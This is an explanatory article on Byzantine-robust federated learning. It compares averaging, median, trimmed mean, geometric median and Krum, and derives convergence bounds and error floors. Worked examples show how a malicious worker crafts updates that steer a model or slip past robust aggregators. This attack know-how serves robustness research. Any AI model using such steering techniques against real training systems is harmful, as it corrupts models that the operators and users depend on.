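# Can Byzantine participants in federated learning only stall training, or can they steer it to poor solutions?

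## What is a Byzantine participant, and what separates stalling from steering?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay where people produced them, for instance on their phones. Each participant computes a correction to the model from its own data and sends only that correction to a central server, which combines the corrections and adjusts the model. Because the server never sees the data, it cannot directly check that a correction is right. Some participants may send wrong corrections, through a fault or on purpose, and researchers call these participants Byzantine.

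Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) write in *A Little Is Enough* that Byzantine participants can "interrupt or control the learning process". These are different threats, because a participant who interrupts training wastes everyone's time, while one who controls it decides what the finished model will be.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its usual procedure. A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters; one of the small image classifiers in their experiments has 1,663,370 of them. Training means changing these numbers over many rounds, and a round runs as follows:

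1. The server picks some of the participants at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each of them, a *worker* (many papers say "client"), computes an update on its own data.
3. The workers send their updates to the server.
4. The server aggregates the updates, in the basic version by averaging them, and moves the model accordingly.

In the simplest case the update is a gradient. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and the gradient records how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, downhill. With n workers, a model w and gradients g₁ to gₙ, the server computes

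$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

where γ, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. McMahan and colleagues weight each gradient by the worker's share of the training examples. In their better-known variant, Federated Averaging, each worker takes many steps by itself and returns a whole model, and the server averages the models. In both variants the server computes a weighted sum of whatever arrives. Their paper does mention workers that send corrupted updates, in a list of practical problems that it leaves out of scope.

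### Valleys, hilltops and passes

Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero, and such a *stationary point* need not be a good place to stop. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, use a one-parameter loss that shows why:

$$F(w) = \frac{(w^2-1)^2}{4}, \qquad F'(w) = w^3 - w$$

The curve has two valleys, at w = −1 and w = 1, where the loss is 0, and a hilltop between them at w = 0, where the loss is 0.25. At w = 0.5 the gradient is −0.375, so a downhill step goes right, towards 1. At w = −0.5 the gradient is 0.375, so the step goes left, towards −1. At w = 0 the gradient is 0, so the model doesn't move, even though the loss is lower on both sides.

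When a model has many parameters, training rarely encounters a local maximum of the loss. It more often encounters *saddle points*, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as the ground does at a mountain pass. Yin and colleagues point out that many stationary points in neural network training are saddle points far from any minimum.

The usual mathematical goal of training does not capture this difference. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) aim for any point where the gradient is zero, because finding the lowest point of a neural network's loss may be NP-hard (nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems). Both the hilltop at 0 and the valley at 1 meet that goal. This is mostly harmless without attackers, since ordinary gradient descent almost always moves off a saddle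 point eventually, but with attackers, training can converge without finding a good model.

### The Byzantine worker

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) coined the term with a story about generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors. In federated learning, a Byzantine worker is one that may send any vector. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes, along with deliberate attacks. Baruch and colleagues include an attacker who controls only the connection between worker and server, so the device itself may be working correctly.

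There are n workers, of which f are Byzantine, and the server does not know which ones. Training should minimise the *honest objective*, the average loss over only the honest workers' data.

Theorists usually assume the worst attacker they can describe. In an earlier version of the same paper, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine workers know the server's aggregation rule and every vector the other workers send, and that they can act together. Yin and colleagues also assume that they know the data on all machines and can adapt from round to round. The assumption has barely changed since. The defence *ProDiGy* (2025) allows attackers the same knowledge and freedom to collude, and requires only that they make up less than half of the workers. If they made up more than half, they could imitate an honest majority, and no rule based only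 on the updates could distinguish them from the honest workers.

The attacker also cannot alter the server's program or change what honest workers send, and in the model of Yin and colleagues it cannot predict the server's random numbers. A dishonest server would be a different and worse problem. Blanchard and colleagues assume the server is reliable and note that standard replication techniques can remove this single point of failure. *FL-OA* (2026), which adds an outside auditor to the system, assumes that the auditor is honest too, citing legal regulation and company reputation.

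Guarantees proved under this worst-case convention also hold against weaker attackers, but an attack that requires knowing everything proves much less about real deployments, where a hijacked phone does not see what a million other phones send. Baruch and colleagues showed that a group of corrupted workers can estimate the others' updates from its own data if all workers draw their data from the same distribution. Federated workers usually do not share a distribution, since each phone's data reflects its owner, so this method only partly applies to them.

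### From stalling to steering

*Stalling* means slowing training or stopping it from settling, without controlling where it ends. *Steering* means making training settle at a model worse than, or different from, the one honest training would reach. Several outcomes lie between a run that never settles and a model that behaves as an attacker wants, and the two-valley curve can illustrate most of them.

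| Outcome | On the two-valley curve | Stalling or steering? |
|---|---|---|
| No convergence | The model keeps jumping about, or runs off to ever larger values | Stalling |
| Slower convergence | The model reaches the valley at 1, after many more rounds | Stalling |
| Settling near the right solution | The model stops at 0.95 instead of 1 | Steering, on a small scale |
| Being held at a saddle point or false minimum | The model stays near 0 while lower ground lies on both sides | Both |
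| Settling in a genuine but worse minimum | The model ends in a valley with a higher floor | Steering |
| Acquiring behaviour the attacker chose | One parameter leaves no room for it | Steering |

Stopping at 0.95 meets the definition of steering, but few people would care about an offset that small. Steering becomes serious if the offset is large or if the attacker can choose its direction.

Holding the model at a bad point is both stalling and steering. Near the hilltop the true gradient is so small (−0.099 at w = 0.1) that a corruption of the same size can cancel it. The model then stops at a *false minimum*, a point that is not a minimum of the honest objective but where corrupted updates hold training. This is stalling because progress stops although the loss could still fall, and it is steering because the Byzantine workers chose where the model settles. The server also receives a near-zero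 aggregate, the usual sign that training is complete. If the operator stops there and releases the model, the attackers have determined the result.

Adding 0.05w tilts the curve so that the right-hand valley becomes a genuine but worse minimum. Its floor rises to about 0.05, while the floor of the left-hand valley sinks to about −0.05. A run that would have ended on the left can now end on the right, at a higher loss. The honest gradient is zero at the bottom of the right-hand valley, so the honest workers' updates keep the model there even after the attackers leave, and the attackers need to push it over the hill only once. At a false minimum near the hilltop, by contrast, the model starts to roll again as soon as the corrupted updates stop.

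The last outcome in the table includes the *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker selected while ordinary accuracy stays high. Baruch and colleagues give the example of a model that misidentifies one particular person. They call merely preventing convergence "not very interesting" because the attacker gains nothing lasting, and the server detects the problem and can start blocking groups of workers to see what changes. That dismissal seems too quick for an attacker who only wants the project to fail, but they are right that the attack is visible, since an operator can hardly overlook a run that never converges.

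Much of the literature does not distinguish stalling from steering. *Power to the Clients* (2025) gives the typical goals of Byzantine attacks as degrading the model's performance or preventing convergence. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes attackers as trying to degrade "the convergence and learning performance". *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) does separate the two, saying that attackers may prevent optimal convergence or force the algorithm to converge to a value they choose. The distinction matters when reading experiments because low accuracy after a fixed number of rounds could mean either that the model is slowly approaching a good solution or that it has settled on a bad one.

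When a loss has several minima, honest runs from different starting points can end at different ones. To judge whether Byzantine workers steered a model that has converged, we therefore need to compare it with a run from the same start without them, or check whether its loss on honest data is worse than the ordinary variation between honest runs can explain.

### Plain averaging gives one worker full control

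Against a server that simply averages, none of these subtleties matter much. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker can then dictate the result, and the proof takes one line. Suppose the server forms any weighted sum of the vectors V₁ to Vₙ that it receives, with weights λ₁ to λₙ, none of them zero. Worker n wants the result to be some vector U, so it sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\right)$$

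When the server adds the weighted updates, the honest terms cancel and U remains. For a plain average, every weight is 1/n, so the formula becomes nU minus the sum of the honest updates.

Three honest workers send gradients of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 for one parameter, and a fourth worker wants the average to be −2. The four gradients must add up to −8, and the honest ones add up to 3, so the fourth worker sends −11. The parameter then increases by twice as much as the honest average of 1 would have decreased it. The same calculation works for each parameter separately, so one worker can set every parameter of a large model in the same round.

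Blanchard and colleagues conclude only that one worker "can prevent convergence", but their lemma supports a much stronger conclusion, as a few more rounds show. Suppose the model is at w = 3 and the honest workers' losses are ½(w − 2.0)², ½(w − 1.8)² and ½(w − 2.2)², which yield the gradients above. The honest workers alone would train the model to w = 2. The fourth worker aims for w = 5 and sets the average gradient to w − 5 in every round. The learning rate is 0.1.

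| Round | Model before | Sum of honest gradients | Fourth worker sends | Average | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | −11.00 | −2.00 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 3.60 | −10.80 | −1.80 | 3.38 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 4.14 | −10.62 | −1.62 | 3.54 |

Each round removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 5, so less than one per cent of it is left after 44 rounds. The attacker could have moved the model there in the first round by sending −83, but the slow route looks healthier because the average gradient shrinks steadily towards zero, as it does in a run that is converging well. The attacker could have chosen any other target, so one worker in four has full control over where the model ends up. On this single-valley loss, the attacker must keep sending −9 at w = 5 to balance the honest gradients, or the model drifts back to 2. On the two-valley curve, it could leave once the model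 had crossed the hill.

In the table, the fourth worker's messages always equal w − 14, which is what an honest worker would send if its data favoured the value 14. So this attacker doesn't need to see anyone's updates or break the protocol. Sufficiently distorted training data would be enough, and *FL-OA* counts data tampering among its threats. With more complicated losses, the attacker needs to know or guess the sum of the honest workers' updates, but a wrong guess shifts the average by only 1/n of the error. The attacker can also correct later guesses, because the server sends out the new model every round, and the change in the model, divided by the learning rate, equals the last average up to sign.

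Giving the Byzantine worker a weight of zero would solve the problem, but as Blanchard and colleagues note, this requires knowing which worker is Byzantine. Instead of averaging, the server could adopt the single update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This rule withstands one Byzantine worker but not two. Suppose the honest workers again send 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, while one attacker sends −11 to pull the mean down and a second sends −2. The mean of the five numbers is then −2, and because the rule always picks the update nearest the mean, the server adopts the second attacker's −2.

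Attackers can therefore steer training that uses averaging. The open question is how far they can steer it under a robust aggregation rule, which replaces averaging and limits how far f arbitrary updates can move the result. The median is a simple example. If the honest gradients are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, the median of all four is 0.9 whether the fourth worker sends −11 or minus a billion, and no value it sends can move the median outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1. The attacker can still push the result within that range in every round of training.

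## What do the convergence guarantees promise, and under which assumptions?

When a model has one parameter, the middle of the honest updates has an obvious meaning. With many parameters, each update is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the middle can reasonably be defined in several ways. The convergence theorems cover many of these definitions at once because they assume only that the server's aggregate stays within a certain distance of the honest average. They show what training achieves under that assumption.

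### Four aggregation rules

Suppose five workers train a model with two parameters. Four are honest and send the gradients (1.0, 2.1), (1.2, 2.0), (0.6, 2.8) and (1.6, 1.5), whose average is (1.1, 2.1). The fifth is Byzantine and sends (−10, −10). Plain averaging gives (−1.12, −0.32), so the model would move roughly the wrong way.

The *coordinate-wise median* handles each parameter separately. For the first parameter, the server sorts the values −10, 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 and takes the middle one, 1.0. For the second, it gets 2.0. The result, (1.0, 2.0), is a vector that no worker sent.

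The *trimmed mean* also works parameter by parameter. The server deletes the f smallest and f largest values and averages the other n − 2f. For the first parameter, it deletes −10 and 1.6, and the rest average 0.93. For the second, the trimmed mean is 1.87.

The *geometric median* treats each vector as a whole. Roberts and Smyth (2022), in *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give it as the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors received:

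$$\arg\min_{g}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|g-g_i\|$$

The ordinary average minimises the sum of *squared* distances to the workers' vectors, so a vector twice as far away pulls it twice as hard. The geometric median minimises the sum of the distances themselves, so every vector has the same pull, however far away it is. To find the geometric median, the server can start from the average and repeatedly compute a new weighted average, weighting each vector by one over its distance from the current estimate. In the example, this leads to (1.03, 2.05).

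*Krum*, Blanchard and colleagues' rule, picks one of the vectors received. For each vector, the server sums the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours (two in this case), then adopts the vector with the lowest sum. The gradient (1.2, 2.0) has the lowest sum, 0.46, while the attacker's is more than 500. An honest worker's sum excludes very distant vectors, so one attacker can no longer help another by dragging the mean away from the honest vectors. Krum requires n > 2f + 2.

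All four rules cope with (−10, −10). A more careful attacker sends (1.5, 1.6), close to the honest gradient (1.6, 1.5).

| Rule | Result against (−10, −10) | Distance from honest average | Result against (1.5, 1.6) | Distance from honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−1.12, −0.32) | 3.28 | (1.18, 2.00) | 0.13 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.14 | (1.20, 2.00) | 0.14 |
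| Trimmed mean | (0.93, 1.87) | 0.29 | (1.23, 1.90) | 0.24 |
| Geometric median | (1.03, 2.05) | 0.09 | (1.20, 2.00) | 0.14 |
| Krum | (1.20, 2.00) | 0.14 | (1.50, 1.60) | 0.64 |

Krum now selects the attacker's vector, because its two close neighbours give it the lowest score, 0.27. Plain averaging does best against this attack, since one vector in five can't move the average far if it is close to the honest ones. Robust rules protect against large manipulations but still let small ones through.

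### The angle condition and the distance condition

The first general guarantee concerned direction. Write g for the true gradient and R for the server's aggregate. Blanchard and colleagues require that, for some fixed angle α below 90 degrees,

$$\langle \mathbb{E}[R],\, g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \;>\; 0$$

The left side measures how far the expected aggregate points along the true gradient. If it is positive, the step goes downhill on average. A second requirement limits how much the aggregate may vary around its expectation.

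Krum meets the condition only if the honest workers' gradients are accurate enough. In practice, each worker estimates its gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the estimate is noisy. Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires the length of the true gradient to exceed the typical size of this noise multiplied by a factor that grows with n and f. For 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, this factor is about 9.7.

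This requirement is demanding, and it gets harder to meet as training succeeds. Near a stationary point, the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise usually does not. If the gradient shrinks tenfold, the workers need batches a hundred times as large to keep the same ratio of noise to gradient. The 2017 theorem that the gradient converges to zero assumes that the noise shrinks along with it, which Farhadkhani and colleagues count among the assumptions that practice often violates. Blanchard and colleagues say their result should be interpreted as reaching a region where the landscape is almost flat, and they acknowledge that Byzantine workers can exploit the noise there to bias the server's choice.

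Their theorem also requires the loss to be roughly bowl-shaped far from the origin, a requirement that some common neural networks don't meet. Roberts and Smyth dropped this requirement and proved a slightly weaker form of convergence. They kept the angle condition, though, and proving that a rule like Krum satisfies it still requires an assumption about noise.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced the angle with a distance. A rule is *κ-robust* if, for every possible set S of n − f workers,

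$$\|R-\bar g_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|g_i-\bar g_S\|^2$$

where the bar marks the average over S. The sum on the right, divided by n − f, is the spread of the updates in S. The server does not know which set is the honest one, so the inequality has to hold for all of them. It must also hold whatever the vectors are, which makes κ a property of the rule alone. Anyone can work it out without knowing the model, the data or the noise. If all honest workers send the same vector, the spread is zero and the rule must return exactly that vector.

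No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), and a small case shows why. Suppose 13 of 17 workers send 0 and 4 send 1. If the 4 are Byzantine, the honest workers all agree and the rule has to return 0. But the 4 could instead be honest workers with unusual data, with 4 of the others Byzantine. The server receives the same 17 messages in both cases, so the rule still returns 0. The honest average is now 4/13, so the squared error is 16/169, while the honest spread is 36/169. The ratio is 16/36, or about 0.44, which equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 17 and f = 4.

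*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the following coefficients for the standard rules, rewritten in terms of n and f. The last column gives their values for 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine.

| Rule | Proven κ | Value for n = 17, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 3.85 |
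| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 8.35 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 8.35 |
| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 8.67 |
| Least possible for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.44 |

These values are proven upper bounds, so a rule may do better than its entry. The trimmed mean still differs from the other three rules, because its κ falls to zero as f does, while their proven κ never falls below 4.

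Allouah and colleagues proposed a repair called nearest neighbour mixing. Before aggregating, the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, itself included. If the original rule has coefficient κ, adding mixing gives a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). This is a large improvement when f is a small fraction of n. For Krum with 4 of 17 workers Byzantine, however, the bound is 23.8, which is worse than Krum's 8.67 without mixing. Wang and colleagues give a general threshold, which shows that for Krum's value of κ, mixing improves the proven guarantee only if fewer than about 10 per cent of workers are Byzantine. Mixing still raised Krum's accuracy in Allouah and colleagues' experiments with 4 of 17 workers Byzantine, so the proven constants are a poor guide to practice at this size.

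### What one step achieves

The aggregation error Δ is the distance between the aggregate R and the true gradient g of the honest objective F. How much can it spoil a single step? The answer needs one assumption about the loss, *L-smoothness*: the gradient changes by at most L times the distance that the model moves. It follows, as Roberts and Smyth state, that if the model moves from w to w + s, the change in the loss has an upper limit:

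$$F(w+s)-F(w)\;\le\;\langle g,s\rangle+\frac{L}{2}\|s\|^2$$

Suppose the server takes a step with learning rate 1/L. Then s is −R/L, and

$$F(w-R/L)\le F(w)-\frac{1}{2L}\Big(2\langle g,R\rangle-\|R\|^2\Big)$$

The expression in brackets equals ‖g‖² − ‖R − g‖², as multiplying out the last square confirms, and ‖R − g‖ is Δ. So

$$F(w)-F(w-R/L)\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|^2-\Delta^2}{2L}$$

The step lowers the loss by at least this much, whatever the Byzantine workers send. As long as the true gradient is longer than Δ, they can slow the descent but cannot stop or reverse it. Once the gradient is shorter than Δ, the right side is negative and the inequality no longer guarantees that the loss will fall.

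For the three honest workers whose losses were ½(w − 2.0)², ½(w − 1.8)² and ½(w − 2.2)², L is 1, and a fourth worker can move the median by at most 0.1. At w = 3, the true gradient is 1, and a step lowers the loss by at least 0.495, compared with 0.5 without an attacker. At w = 2.05, the true gradient is 0.05. If the attacker sends a huge positive number, the median becomes 0.15, the step takes the model to 1.90, and the loss rises from 0.00125 to 0.005. This increase of 0.00375 is the largest the inequality allows.

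To turn this into a statement about a whole run, we need to know how large Δ can be, which depends on how much honest workers disagree. The usual measure has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F(w)\|^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\|\nabla F(w)\|^2$$

G measures the constant part of the disagreement, which remains even where the overall gradient is zero because different models fit different workers' data best. In the example just given, G² is 0.027 and B is zero. B measures the disagreement that grows with the overall gradient. Two workers with losses ½w² and 1½w² both want w = 0, but their gradients are w and 3w, which differ more the further w is from 0. For them G is zero and B² is ¼. Many papers assume B = 0, but Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that this assumption fails even for simple least-squares regression.

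If workers send exact gradients and the rule is κ-robust, then Δ² is at most κ(G² + B²‖g‖²). Adding up the descent inequality over T rounds, and using the fact that the loss cannot fall below its lowest value F*, gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\kappa B^2}\left(\frac{2L\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{T}+\kappa G^2\right)$$

As training continues, the first term in the brackets disappears, leaving the second, the *error floor* κG²/(1 − κB²). Attackers can therefore slow convergence, but they cannot keep the average squared gradient above this floor forever.

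The guarantee divides by 1 − κB², so it holds only when κB² is below 1. When κB² reaches 1, honest workers disagree enough for attackers to hide a change that cancels the whole gradient, however large the gradient is. With 4 of 17 workers Byzantine, a perfect aggregation rule would tolerate B² up to 2.25. With the proven values of κ, the limit on B² is 0.26 for the trimmed mean and 0.12 for Krum.

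The server has no access to the true gradient, so it cannot identify the round in which that gradient was smallest. In the algorithm of Allouah and colleagues, it returns the model at which the *aggregate* was smallest. For B = 0, they prove that the squared gradient at that model is at most 4κG² + 4L(F(w₀) − F*)/T. The server can therefore choose a good round using only the aggregates, but the floor is four times as high.

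### Noise, and how momentum removes it

Workers rarely compute exact gradients, because that would mean going through all their data in every round. Ruan and colleagues analysed the usual case, where each worker's estimate is correct on average and its noise has a mean squared size of at most σ². For robust training without momentum they prove that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\kappa B^2}\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{F(w_0)-F^*+\sigma^2}{\sqrt{T}}+\kappa\,(G^2+\sigma^2)\right)$$

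The symbol 𝒪 hides constant factors, including L, so the formula can't be used for numerical forecasts. The part that disappears now shrinks like 1/√T, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. The earlier floor remains, and noise adds another. Noise spreads the honest updates apart just as different data do, and a κ-robust rule may err in proportion to the spread, whatever its cause.

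Larger batches reduce this new floor. Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, proved for a rule that filters out outlying gradients that with sufficiently large batches the remaining error depends only on the differences between workers' data. *Momentum* achieves this more cheaply. Each honest worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that:

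$$m_t=\beta\, m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_t$$

With β = 0.9, the newest gradient has weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09, then 0.081, and so on. If the noise in different rounds is independent, this averaging cuts its mean squared size to one nineteenth. Farhadkhani and colleagues explain that the honest workers' momentums draw closer to one another as training proceeds, which leaves Byzantine workers less room to do harm. The drawback is that the running average lags, because it includes gradients computed on earlier versions of the model.

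Ruan and colleagues deal with the lag by setting β closer to 1 as the learning rate gets smaller. Their bound for training with momentum has the same 1/√T rate and the floor κG²/(1 − κB²), but no noise floor. Averaging over time cannot remove the remaining floor, because a worker with unusual data sends unusual gradients in every round. They also prove matching lower bounds, so no analysis could remove either floor for the whole class of κ-robust rules.

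In experiments without attacks, 17 honest workers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. When the workers had similar data but computed each gradient from a single example, the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging, and momentum closed the gap. When the workers had very different data and used large batches, momentum made almost no difference and a gap remained. Robust rules can therefore perform worse than averaging even when no worker is Byzantine.

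### What a small gradient is worth

All these bounds concern the size of the gradient. Whether a small gradient means a good model depends on the shape of the loss. The usual assumption under which it does is the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition*: for some constant μ above zero and every model w,

$$\|\nabla F(w)\|^2\;\ge\;2\mu\,\big(F(w)-F^*\big)$$

The condition means that the slope can be small only where the loss is close to its lowest value. The loss ½(w − 2)², which has a single valley, satisfies it with μ = 1. A loss that satisfies the condition may reach its lowest value at several points, but it has no hilltops, saddle points or higher valleys where gradient descent could stop.

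Under this condition, Ruan and colleagues obtain a much stronger result. If workers use momentum and the learning rate falls in the second half of training, the excess loss of the *last* model shrinks like 1/T down to a floor of order κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)). This floor limits how much worse than the best model Byzantine workers can make the final one in the long run. If honest workers all have the same data, G is zero, so the floor vanishes and the attackers can only delay training.

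Without the condition, the theorem's guarantee can be met at a bad flat place as well as a good one. Suppose a theorem guarantees a gradient no longer than 0.1 on the two-valley curve. Models between about 0.95 and 1.05 meet this bound, as do their mirror images on the left and everything between −0.1 and 0.1, around the hilltop. The loss is about 0.002 at w = 0.95 but 0.245 at w = 0.1, which is almost the worst value between the valleys. If one valley is deeper than the other, the bound can still be met in the shallower one. Stronger theorems rule out saddle points, but they need further assumptions and other algorithms.

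Without the condition, the bound also applies only to an average over all rounds, so single rounds may be worse. Theorists often address this by having the server return the model from a randomly chosen round, as Allouah and colleagues do in the noisy version of their algorithm. The theorem doesn't cover the model operators normally keep, which is either the last one or the one with the best test result.

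### When the assumptions fail

The theorems need an honest majority, and the guarantee weakens well before that majority is lost. With 17 workers, the smallest possible κ is 0.44 when 4 are Byzantine and 8 when 8 are. When half the workers are Byzantine, n − 2f is zero and κ has no finite value. Some methods tolerate fewer Byzantine workers than this, and Data and Diggavi's tolerates at most a quarter.

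Smoothness matters because the server chooses each step from the slope at the current parameters. If the slope can change abruptly, a step based on a correct gradient can still increase the loss. On the V-shaped loss |w|, a step of 0.1 from w = 0.01 raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.09. Many neural networks have losses with such kinks, and nobody knows the smoothness constant L for most networks, so operators find the learning rate by trial and error.

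If the noise or the heterogeneity is unbounded, so is Δ. Heterogeneity is the more serious problem in federated learning because it does harm even without an attacker. If three honest workers send 0 and two send 10, the average is 4 but the median is 0, so the two workers with different data have no influence on the result. An attacker need only leave this bias in place or increase it slightly.

The server must also know f, or at least guess it, since the trimmed mean and Krum both use it as a setting. If the guess is too low, Byzantine values can survive the trimming. Suppose honest workers send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and two Byzantine workers send −11 and −1000. A trimmed mean set for one attacker deletes −1000 and 1.2 and averages the rest to about −3.1. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that when the guess is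 too low, the loss can grow without limit, even if it satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition.

Overestimating the number of Byzantine workers lowers accuracy. If a rule can withstand up to f̂ Byzantine workers and only f are present, its κ is at least f̂/(n − f − f̂), which grows with f̂. With 16 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, this lower bound is 0.5 if the estimate is correct and 1.4 if the estimate is 7. Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with 16 workers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where random guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. The table shows some of their results, in per cent.

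| Server's guess | 0 Byzantine, very different data | 0 Byzantine, similar data | 4 Byzantine, very different data | 4 Byzantine, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

The Byzantine workers sent only random numbers, a very crude attack, yet underestimating their number, f, by one still ruined the model. Overestimating f reduced performance by at most a few points when workers had similar data. When their data differed greatly, the loss was 11 points with attackers present and 22 without. An operator who cannot estimate f should therefore guess high, but the loss is large in the setting most typical of federated learning, where workers' data differ greatly.

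Rules without such a setting have the same drawback. The geometric median and the coordinate-wise median do not take f as an input, but they withstand any minority of Byzantine workers, so the lower limit on κ for the largest possible f̂ applies to them in every round. With 16 workers, all honest, κ is therefore at least 0.78. Wang and colleagues propose a rule that ignores every update beyond a certain distance, and report that it stays robust if the server always assumes that about half the workers are Byzantine. The limit from Chen and colleagues would apply to this rule as well.

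### Local steps and sampled workers

Most of these theorems assume a simpler system than is usual in federated learning, in which every worker takes part in every round and computes one gradient each time.

In Federated Averaging, honest workers drift apart as each takes many steps alone. If the workers whose data favour 1.8 and 2.2 start at w = 3 with a learning rate of 0.1, their updates differ by 0.04 after one local step and by 0.26 after ten. The useful part of the updates grows too, but a rule whose error is proportional to the spread can now make a larger error in a single round. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for any number H of local steps, with exact gradients and B = 0. The learning rate has to shrink in proportion to H, the vanishing part of the bound shrinks like 1/T^(2/3), and the floor is 90κG². The factor of 90 makes the guarantee weak, but the theorem shows that local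 steps need not raise the floor without limit.

Sampling is more awkward, because an honest majority among all workers does not guarantee one among those the server happens to pick. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server picks 10 at random in each round. The chance of drawing exactly k Byzantine workers is

$$P(k)=\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{10-k}\Big/\binom{100}{10}$$

Summing this from k = 5 to 10 gives 0.0255. At least half the sampled workers are therefore Byzantine in about one round in 39, and in those rounds no aggregation rule offers any guarantee. The chance of at least one such round in a run of 100 is 92 per cent. The server also can't rely on the overall proportion and prepare for only 2 Byzantine workers in 10, since 32 per cent of samples contain more than 2. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis of sampled workers by Allouah and others, in which the server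 must therefore allow for a larger Byzantine fraction in the sample than in the population.

The chance that at least half of the sampled workers are Byzantine falls quickly as the sample grows, to about one round in 1,500 when the server picks 20 workers. Momentum works less well with sampling, because a worker that takes part in every tenth round averages gradients computed on models that are long out of date.

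If the attackers control the update in a single round, they can move the model anywhere unless the server limits the length of the step. The lasting effect depends on the shape of the loss function. If it has a single valley, later rounds bring the model back, so the attack only delays training. On the two-valley curve, one such round can be enough to move the model over the hill permanently.

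## Does the remaining error shift the solution in a direction the attacker chooses?

The convergence theorems limit the size of the remaining error but not its direction. An error of a given size can make the model fluctuate around the right solution or settle some distance from it, and only the second is steering. Convex losses are best for distinguishing the two because they have no saddle points or bad minima, so if training settles at the wrong model, the shape of the loss can't be the reason.

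In the earlier example, three honest workers have losses that are lowest at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and a fourth worker attacks a server that uses the median. The attacker can shift the median gradient by at most 0.1. If it picks the sign of the shift at random in every round and the learning rate is 0.1, the model fluctuates around 2, typically about 0.02 away. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 shrinks the fluctuation to about 0.007. If the attacker always shifts the gradient in the same direction, the model settles at 1.9 or 2.1, and a lower learning rate only delays this. The attacker can also make the model settle at a point in between, such as 2.05, by sending the gradients of a worker whose loss is lowest at 2.1.

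### Three workers, one of them possibly Byzantine

A smaller example shows that, in general, no aggregation rule can remove this offset. Three workers train a model with one parameter, and at most one of them is Byzantine. Their losses are ½(w + 1)², ½w² and ½(w − 1)², which are lowest at −1, 0 and 1. Even if the server receives the complete loss functions, so that noise and the number of rounds no longer matter, it cannot identify which two workers are honest.

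| Honest workers' losses are lowest at | Best model for them | Error if the server answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the server's answer to the left helps if the honest pair is −1 and 0, but does equal harm if it is 0 and 1. The answer's distances from the two pairs' midpoints, −0.5 and 0.5, always add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5. Answering at random doesn't help, because the expected distances also add up to at least 1.

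The attacker needs no special skill to shift the solution in a direction it chooses. It computes gradients exactly as an honest worker with unusual data would, so no test of the updates alone can identify it as an attacker.

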